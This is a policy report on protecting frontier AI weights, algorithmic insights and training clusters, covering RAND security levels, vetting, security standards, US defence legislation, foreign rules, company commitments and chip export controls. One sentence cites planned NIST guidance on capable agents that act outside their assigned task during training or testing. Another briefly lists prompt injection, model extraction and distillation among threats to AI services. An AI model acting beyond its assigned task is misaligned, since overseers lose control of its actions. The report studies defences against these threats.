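ISL1 would barely affect an engineer's daily work. She logs in with a second factor and uses an encrypted laptop with intrusion-detection software, but she can still open almost any team's documents. At ISL2, she can see sensitive research only if her team needs it, and she can't discuss it over insecure messaging services. The company also manages her phone and approves her browser extensions. RAND thinks many AI developers already take the measures in both levels.

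ISL3 is the first level that would interfere much with employees' work. They can't use their own laptops or USB drives, and software restricts what they copy or capture from the screen. The company labels and tracks documents, checks desks and devices at random, monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and screens recruits for sensitive jobs. RAND notes that defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already work under similar rules.

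At ISL4, which is meant to stop most operations by intelligence agencies, the rules also cover parts of employees' private lives. Employees need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. They leave their phones outside the secure area, and guards may search them on the way out. They can work remotely only from an approved office. They must also take holidays, so that a colleague can take over their duties and notice anything odd. The company may give each team a slightly different version of a document to trace leaks.

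ISL5 allows no remote work on insights. Staff who know them may discuss them only in approved places, must belong to one closed group of colleagues, and may have to live on or near the site. Only people cleared by a single country can see the most sensitive material, which would exclude many researchers now at American AI companies.

Some of RAND's experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the upper levels needed soundproof rooms and shielding, while most of those from intelligence considered these measures essential. Speech can be picked up even without a microphone. In 2014 researchers at MIT recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of the tiny vibrations it caused in objects such as a crisp packet. That laboratory demonstration doesn't show how often spies use the method, and drawing someone into conversation is usually much easier.

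### Dividing a design among its engineers

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person learns only the part they need. A company might divide a cluster design like this:

| Person | Chip | Network | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Everything | Required speed of each link | Nothing |
| Network engineer | Number and speed of ports | Everything | Expected traffic |
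| Scheduler developer | Memory size and speed | Delay between groups of racks | Everything |
| Technician | Part numbers | Cables in one hall | Nothing |
| Chief architect | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Suppose the scheduler developer wants to know why some racks respond more slowly than others. At ISL1 he opens the network team's files and reads the whole design. At ISL2 his manager asks the network team, which sends only a summary. RAND describes a similar request about a training recipe and follows it through the higher levels.

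At ISL3 the two groups have codenames and separate confidentiality agreements, and the summary goes through a channel that records every transfer. At ISL4 two people must approve it, the file carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient, and each group's data has its own encryption keys. By ISL5 the developer doesn't know who works on the network. He sends his question through an administrator and two people carry the answer over on a checked drive, so a question that once took five minutes might take days.

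Suppose 300 engineers all know the whole design, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 26 percent. Dividing the engineers into three groups of 100, each knowing a different third of the design, leaves that chance unchanged, but the chance that all three parts leak in the same year falls below one in 1,000. This calculation assumes that leaks are independent. Real leaks aren't, since a state that obtained one part would look for someone who knew the others, but it would still have to run several operations instead of one.

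The chief architect is the obvious weakness in the example, because somebody has to make the parts work together, and that person is worth more to a spy than anyone else in the table. ISL5 would ban anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments. RAND concedes that this is particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

An AI coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal the network team's work to a chip designer who has no permission to read it. ISL4 forbids assistants that send code to outside companies, but an internal assistant could still expose one team's code to another. A company that divides its engineers into compartments would need to limit each engineer's assistant to the code that engineer may read.

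### Staff tiers and two-person rules

Compartments limit what one disloyal employee can reveal, and vetting is meant to make disloyal employees rarer. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights.

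| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Acknowledging two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
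| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. The disclosure form, a "Private SF-86", is modelled on the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in.

Two people must approve any critical operation on a protected model or its encryption keys, and for operations on weights at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. These rules protect files much better than know-how, because an engineer can still remember a design even if a second person's presence keeps her from copying it.

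The draft's tiers may also be less graduated than they look. Staff may reach the SL5 network only from inside a secure area, and only SenL-5 holders may enter one without an escort. Read literally, this means that an ordinary researcher needs either the highest clearance or a constant escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working draft, refers instead to unescorted access to the weight enclaves. That would make the rule much more practical, but engineers who know valuable designs and never handle weights might then receive lighter checks.

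### Whether a company can vet its own staff

A company can check an applicant's employment history and court records and interview people who know him, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to see whether he has met a foreign spy. This limit matters most for what RAND calls candidate placement, in which a state trains its own agent to become a strong applicant. The agent may have a genuine degree and no criminal record.

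Companies can't obtain government clearances for their engineers on their own. A US clearance requires a government sponsor and a need to see classified information, according to RAND's work on federal vetting. Most AI research is not classified. David Feith argued in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that counterintelligence has to adjust because so much strategic technology has moved from government laboratories to private companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official quoted by Defense One (2026), thinks China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies".

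Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited. Under the later working draft, government investigators could do the vetting, which provides the strongest assurance but may require new legal powers, or companies could run the five tiers themselves, preferably with information from the government.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't require that help or grant security clearances to the companies' staff.

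Government vetting can also fail. RAND's examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for ideological reasons, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for money. Both held clearances at US agencies. Private checks can probably exclude many of the insiders that ISL3 covers. A company would have good reason to want the government's help in screening out agents trained by a state, but it would still need compartments in case the vetting failed.

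### The costs in speed, recruitment and law

Experts in RAND's study generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the expense. According to a separate RAND study of regulation, overly strict requirements could also limit innovation and shut out small companies.

If new rules slow a company's research by 20 percent, it loses 2.4 months of progress a year. The rules help it stay ahead only if they deny its rivals more than 2.4 months of progress over the same period. They are not worth the delay for a technique that others will discover next month, but they make more sense for a few long-lived secrets. RAND leaves companies to decide which insights deserve protection, so ISL4 need not apply to everyone. A government worried about weapons might also accept a larger delay than a company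 would.

Recruitment is a serious problem because American AI companies depend on foreign researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China is competing for the same people, so a rule that drives away a good engineer could give a rival the knowledge it was supposed to protect.

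In June 2026, the industry briefly faced a much blunter rule. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. According to Just Security, the letter revived fears of a wider crackdown on foreign staff.

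State law limits vetting too. California, where most frontier AI companies are headquartered, requires employers who commission certain background reports to explain the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons, who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Applicants have an equally good reason to want a copy, since a mistaken report could end a career. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Under either change, applicants would need a way to challenge errors.

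California also voids most noncompete agreements, so a company there could not enforce some restrictions it might want to place on departing SenL-5 staff. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an open problem, along with equivalent checks for foreign staff.

Federal law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. The Civil Rights Act has an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but a private vetting scheme wouldn't qualify by itself. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) also requires government vetters to avoid unlawful discrimination, so moving the checks to an agency doesn't remove the problem.

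### The China Initiative and suspicion of Chinese staff

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding and without accusing them of passing on secrets.

In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published an analysis of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

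These numbers don't prove bias, because a programme aimed at the Chinese state would probably have many Chinese defendants, and some were abroad and never stood trial. The academic prosecutions are harder to defend. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after his trial ended without a verdict, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. They did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to China.

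The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutors, but that grouping the cases under one name had encouraged a harmful perception of bias.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin during the last months of the China Initiative and just after it ended. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 percent had considered leaving. A separate analysis of scientific papers showed a steady rise in the number of researchers of Chinese origin moving back to China. The most worried researchers may have been the most likely to answer the survey, which would inflate its percentages. China was also spending more on science, so the initiative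 doesn't necessarily explain every departure.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses a better comparison. It examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which began in the same year as the China Initiative. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries, especially after adjusting for the influence of their papers. The pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than with other countries, but the result suggests that suspicion can reduce scientists' output as well as make them unhappy.

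To protect what its employees know, an AI company has to consider their foreign ties. Linwei Ding's case is one example of the risk, and RAND's list of attacks includes threats against employees' relatives. A state can threaten relatives more easily if they live within its reach, so an engineer with parents in China may need a safe way to report pressure.

Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts instead of their nationality, and examining them more closely only as their access grows. US rules on military technology already use similar criteria, including regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. But someone who visits her parents in Shanghai every year will draw more scrutiny than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio, even if the company asks everyone the same questions. Human reviewers and a right of appeal would help,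 as long as a family visit alone never counts as evidence of disloyalty.

Compartments and two-person rules have less of this problem because they restrict everyone in a given job regardless of background. They also protect against employees no one suspects. A company worried about both espionage and discrimination should probably use these measures as fully as it can before it asks more about anyone's family.

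## Security standards, laws and company commitments

Compartments, vetting and bandwidth caps all slow a company down, so a company with fast rivals has a reason to delay them unless they are required. No US federal law specifies how well an AI company must guard a training cluster it builds for its own use. The Pentagon can set conditions for its suppliers, and the European Union requires "adequate" protection for the most capable models. AI companies also have general security standards, written for other kinds of computer systems, and their own commitments, which they can change.

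### Catalogues, cloud levels and secure rooms

Many US government rules refer to SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls. Each control is a short requirement, such as logging certain events or backing up data. A companion document groups them into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a failure would do.

| Standard | What it does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
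| NIST SP 800-53 | Lists controls for federal computer systems | The agency that authorises the system |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Sets out how an organisation should manage security risks | An accredited certification body |
| SOC 2 | Reports on a service company's own controls | An independent accountant |
| FedRAMP High | Applies about 400 controls to cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data | An independent assessor and a federal agency |
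| Impact Level 6 | Sets Pentagon rules for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret | The Pentagon |
| ICD 705 | Sets building rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets | A government accrediting official |
| NIST SP 800-161 | Gives guidance on risks from suppliers | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 leave many security decisions to the company. Under the ISO standard, the company chooses which parts of its business to cover, assesses their risks and shows an auditor how it manages them. A SOC 2 report describes the company's own controls and, in its fuller version, whether they worked over several months. Neither standard specifies an attacker that the defences must stop, so a company could legitimately hold both and still have little that would delay an intelligence service.

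FedRAMP High and Impact Level 6 are stricter, but each approval covers a particular cloud service, not the cluster where the company trained the model. ICD 705 deals directly with foreign eavesdropping and is the source of the SL5 draft's rules for secure rooms.

### How an overlay adapts a control

An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Its writers decide whether to keep each control in a baseline, drop it, make it stricter or explain how to apply it.

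CP-9, the SP 800-53 control on backups, requires an organisation to copy its data at set intervals and protect the copies. Offices usually risk having too few backups, but a training cluster saves checkpoints all the time, so it risks having too many in places nobody watches. An overlay for training clusters could keep the duty to make copies and add three conditions (an illustration, not NIST's wording): every checkpoint counts as model weights, reading one requires a second person's approval, and the operator deletes old ones on a schedule. An auditor could then pick a checkpoint and ask who was able to read it last month.

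NIST has already written a security overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. The announcement of the draft describes them as basic infrastructure for large-scale AI training. The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline of security controls, which seems low for a cluster that a state might spend a billion dollars attacking.

NIST is also preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 for organisations that deploy AI, from language models to autonomous agents (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI (NIST, 2025). Both projects should help a bank that uses a chatbot, but NIST didn't design either one specifically for the data centres where developers train models.

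### Where the standards fail for training clusters

In February 2026 FAI compared the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a training cluster. It considered the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant, used only to train frontier models. FAI found that the standards work well in their original settings, but that none was designed for this kind of data centre.

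Many controls assume that an operator can put an inspection device between one part of a network and another. But FAI points out that the fast networks that join accelerators have no places to inspect traffic or enforce a rule. An operator might therefore declare the control inapplicable and still pass an audit.

A second problem is that the standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, so a company could keep a complete inventory of its sensitive records and leave out its most expensive file. FAI also thinks they give too little guidance on protecting checkpoint systems.

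Responding to an intruder is also harder in a cluster than in an office. An office security team disconnects the infected machines and rebuilds them, but doing this in a cluster can stop the training run. FAI notes that lost compute time complicates decisions about how to respond. A week's pause at a site as expensive as New Carlisle would waste about $150 million, so the operator may be tempted to keep training and watch the intruder instead.

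Standards for suppliers rely on buyers being able to refuse a bad product. FAI says buyers have less leverage to demand changes because so few companies make AI accelerators and network cards. For sites that aren't classified, current data-centre standards also rarely recommend enough protection against radio emissions.

FAI recommends starting from SP 800-53's high baseline and documenting where the accelerator and management networks need different controls. Operators should treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. They should class the management plane as "Tier-0", security teams' label for systems that control all the others. That means isolating it and vetting its firmware suppliers. FAI also wants a common vocabulary for AI incidents and response plans for stolen weights and sabotaged training runs.

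MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main incident-response guide after a workshop with more than 400 participants. Related guidance would cover training data, models, the machines that run them and the supply chain. A separate document would cover capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or testing.

FAI's plan depends on a general catalogue of security controls being adaptable to training clusters. Comer and Young, who worked on RAND's secure inference site, doubted that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre would achieve much. FAI's own findings partly support this, because an overlay can't create an inspection point that the hardware lacks. But an overlay could fix several of the other gaps cheaply. For example, it could classify checkpoints as weights at no cost, and it could require an isolated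 management plane, which doesn't need a new chip.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

On 27 July 2026 NIST published the first draft of SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson. It is closer to what FAI asked for than anything else the government has released, though it is an analysis with basic recommendations and not yet an overlay. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's work on supercomputers, ask how an AI data centre differs, and divide the computing environment into four zones.

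| Zone | What it holds | What is new compared with a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators, fast networks, training and inference software | Dense accelerators of many types, and a large, fast-changing set of software |
| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished models | Frequent exchanges of data and models with outside systems |
| Access | Logins, data transfer machines, the AI gateway that receives requests | Far more exposure to outsiders |
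| Management | Scheduling, configuration, monitoring, logs | Much more activity to monitor, with more rules to satisfy |

Dividing a site this way makes it easier to say where a rule applies. For example, a company could forbid moving weights from storage to the access zone without approval.

Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats and challenges under 14 headings, including the firmware, shared-chip and multi-site problems that other studies also describe. Several relate more to running a model for users than to theft. Attackers can slow or stop the service by sending requests that need an unusual amount of computation. They can also hide instructions in a prompt, or query a model repeatedly to learn how it classifies inputs and then plan a more precise attack. Poisoned models endanger developers who build on other people's work. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code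 in repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and software.

Auditing is a less obvious problem, because a traditional audit records the state of a system on one day, while a training cluster changes constantly. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logs at every point where the system handles data, and a record that follows the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Tracking that influence is ambitious, since researchers can only estimate how a given document changed a model. The logging also has to avoid slowing the training.

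The recommendations fall into six groups. Operators should guard the access zone, monitor more, build security in from the start, and adopt "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. Critical actions should need a person's approval, although the main example is releasing the wrong model by accident, not copying a secret one.

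The sixth group concerns recovery from faults. After a failure, software can recompute only the lost part of a training step instead of restarting from a checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this to save time and money. It could also help with security if fewer restarts mean fewer routine reads of whole checkpoints, because a thief's copying would then stand out more.

Guo and Tomlinson give only one sentence to a cap on outgoing data, the most relevant measure against weight theft, and don't suggest a rate. They also don't set security levels or define classes of attacker, so an operator could follow all six groups of advice without knowing whether the result would stop a gang, a state or neither.

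The draft also leaves out the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson do discuss insiders and suppliers as threats, but the detailed work on those areas belongs to a related project. A good share of the known attacks therefore fall outside the draft, including Linwei Ding's thefts and the cheap strike on a key component that Gladstone's investigators imagined. The National Security Agency has since covered one of the missing areas with guidance on applying zero trust to industrial control systems, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The guidance is mainly for military and defence-industry networks, but the same kinds of equipment run a data centre's cooling.

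Public comments on SP 800-239 closed on 25 September, and no revised version seems to have been published yet. The law firm Wiley Rein had encouraged companies to comment. In its client alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the firm observes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but assigns more of the work to data-centre operators than to model owners or tenants. Operators will presumably want some of that work reassigned, since they would have to pay for it.

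### What the US defence act requires

NIST wrote the draft because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan is a policy statement and can't bind private companies. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, goes further in three sections.

Section 1513, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), is the most important for AI companies. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards and then impose it on contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. They must protect weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms", so the framework covers algorithmic insights as well as files. Cluster designs aren't on the list, though they might count among the "associated components" of a system.

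The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle intelligence and other sensitive military work. That probably puts the top tier well above RAND's SL2. But the Pentagon must also weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development, and the duty applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so it doesn't bind developers that sell it nothing.

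Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy for securing its own AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats the policy must cover, including model tampering and extraction, and gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for a report to Congress. Section 6601 addresses theft by foreign states. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA must develop guidance that identifies which parts of the AI supply chain or development process would most help an adversary. The NSA has no deadline and can publish the guidance in classified form.

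### What has come of it

Little progress is publicly visible so far. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by another law firm, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a progress report by 16 June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* later noted that the date had passed, but did not establish whether the Pentagon had delivered the report. Such reports go to congressional committees, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one is late or has been delivered privately.

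Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework, where feasible, on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors. CMMC's second phase would have made certification by outside assessors a condition of many more contracts from 10 November. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the Pentagon suspended this phase on 13 July and began a review to reduce the burden on contractors. The suspension probably matters more than a missed date. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and took years to finish, according to Crowell & Moring, which is a discouraging precedent for having AI rules by 2028.

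In September the NSA issued guidance on copying with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, though not obviously in response to section 6601. The agencies warned about distillation, or copying a model through its answers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that they named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. They advised American developers to look for unusual accounts, subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, and share what they learn. These measures don't protect training clusters, because distillation is done through the same public service that customers use.

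Sharing threat information may also be legally riskier now. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to share this information. It expired on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and Congress was still considering renewal in April.

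### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, for reasons unrelated to AI (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

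The most ambitious proposal for data centres came in June, when Houchin (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asked the Pentagon to build and test secure prototypes that could resist attacks by states. The programme would have included devices that run a model while preventing anyone from extracting its weights, and would have estimated the cost of building secure sites or converting old ones. The House adopted a Houchin amendment, but the summary in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes only an assessment of existing security frameworks and tools. If the summary is accurate, the House dropped the part that would have supplied the cost estimates missing from the SL5 draft.

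The House also adopted an amendment that would require the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Another would give operationally critical contractors 72 hours to report any Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware they discover in certain networks. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* extends this programme to AI still in development.

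A stricter rule shows how hard it is to legislate about the supply chain. The House committee chairman's version of the bill barred the Pentagon from leasing land for private data centres unless the company agreed not to use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026), an Army official objected that the rule would drive companies away from secure federal land. The objection is reasonable, because many critical components come mostly from China and a company could avoid the rule by building on private land, where physical security might be weaker.

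The Senate committee's version contains less about AI data centres. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that this version would standardise the armed services' use of the Risk Management Framework, the process federal bodies use to choose and check SP 800-53 controls. That could make a future overlay for AI easier to apply consistently.

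### Europe, Britain and China

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a more general duty, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to models offered in the EU even if the cluster is elsewhere.

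"Adequate" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final text has no RAND level, but its minimum list of attackers is close to SL3's.

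The code is more specific about weights than Guo and Tomlinson are. Under the code, companies should keep an inventory of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, restrict and monitor access, screen staff, and have outsiders test the defences. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same goals. Companies must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of discovering a serious security breach, including theft of weights. The code covers algorithmic insights and cluster designs in much less detail. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible because a thief could download the better model for free.

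Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act another way.

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025, with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI later turned it into a technical standard. The code applies to AI in general, so frontier developers get much the same advice as small businesses that run chatbots. Britain has also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 would cover most commercial data centres of one megawatt or more, a threshold far below the power a training cluster uses.

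China relies on an older, compulsory system, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. Operators grade each network from one to five according to the harm its failure could cause. They must register networks at level two and above with the police, and a licensed assessor must test those at level three and above at least once a year. Like NIST's baselines, these grades are based on potential harm rather than on the attackers a network can withstand, so they don't translate into RAND levels. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, so their more valuable secrets are chip designs, cluster software and training methods.

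### What the companies promise

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to guard unreleased model weights. Their later safety frameworks are more specific, and most tie the level of security to what a model can do.

| Company | Promise | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3 standard, in use since May 2025) | Protection against most criminals, corporate spies and insiders, but not against states that single out the company or the most sophisticated insiders | Close to SL3, but weaker on insiders |
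| Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | Recommended security that rises with a model's abilities | SL2 for dangerous weapons or hacking skills, SL3 for greatly speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | A list of controls for models with "High" capability, including outside audits | None stated |
| xAI (framework of August 2025) | Protection against a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Between SL2 and SL3 |

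Only Google uses RAND's scale directly. The other entries in the last column are judgements based on the attackers each company names, and they compare promises rather than actual defences. Google presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security does little good if a thief can take a similar model from another.

Before 2026 Anthropic had made the strictest kind of promise, which was to hold back or pause if a model became dangerous enough to need better security than the company had, until its defences caught up. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped this unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes security goals and reports on its progress, including research into unconventional ways of protecting its systems.

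Anthropic argued that some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach and would probably need government help. Anthropic described RAND's view fairly, but the argument is stronger for SL5 than for SL4. The pause was also the only part of the old policy that would have had serious consequences for Anthropic if it fell behind on security. A competitor might answer that a pause would only have let a company with worse defences take the lead, and that objection is hard to dismiss while no other company has made the same promise.

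The companies' actual security appears to match the weaker of these commitments. The December report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which implies that both might keep out a criminal gang under favorable conditions. In the four frameworks, no company commits to protection from a state today, and Google's SL4 is for models that can automate AI research.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

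California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives companies' own promises legal force. It took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. If a company doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

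Procurement is the more common way for NIST guidance to become mandatory. The guidance is voluntary for private companies until a regulation or contract refers to it. According to Wiley Rein, federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP now require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and some purchases require SP 800-161. A final version of SP 800-239 could become mandatory the same way, without new legislation.

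Falsely claiming to meet the security requirements of a signed government contract can amount to fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a business that had bought one of its units paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements. That sum is small compared with the price of a cluster, and losing the right to bid for government work would be much worse for a contractor.

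Private contracts work in a similar way. A developer that rents a cluster can require the provider to follow a security standard, and the provider can pass the same terms on to its suppliers. This works best when the developer has alternatives, because one that urgently needs 100,000 accelerators is unlikely to reject a deal over a firmware clause. Export licences for chips can also carry security conditions.

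Insurance seems to do less to improve security here than in ordinary business. Insurers ask applicants about measures such as two-factor login and backups, and charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. But cyber policies mostly pay for interrupted business, data recovery and legal claims. They usually exclude the lost value of a stolen trade secret, which is the main loss when someone copies a cluster design, so insurers have little reason to inspect the defences against such theft. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

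Most existing checks compare a company's documents with a list. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant tests the controls that the company describes, and the EU's AI Office relies largely on what developers send it, although it can ask for more. These checks can find a missing policy or an unencrypted disk, but they can't establish whether a site would withstand an OC5 operation. The only direct way to test that is to have a capable team attack the site.

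The US government has red teams, which attack systems to test them. The fiscal 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from eliminating some of its red teams without first giving Congress a certification. But those teams exist to test the Pentagon's own programmes, and a private developer would have to invite them to test its systems.

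## How restricted chips are bought, smuggled and rented, and the controls against it

American AI companies can largely decide how well to guard their own clusters, but US export controls limit where chipmakers can send their accelerators. Shipping a restricted chip to China without a US licence is an offence, often even for foreign companies, because the rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls.

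China has good reason to look for ways around the chip controls. According to a July 2026 United Nations report cited by Mint, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. A Chinese company that wants to use more American chips can buy them through a foreign subsidiary, smuggle them into China, or rent time on a cluster in another country.

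### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore orders accelerators for a data centre there, a control based only on destination would not cover them, because the chips never go to China. Since October 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the government's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

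BIS later created some doubt about this requirement by announcing that it wouldn't enforce a broader set of chip controls, the AI Diffusion rule. In May 2026, it issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule didn't affect it. BIS did let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips already in place until further notice.

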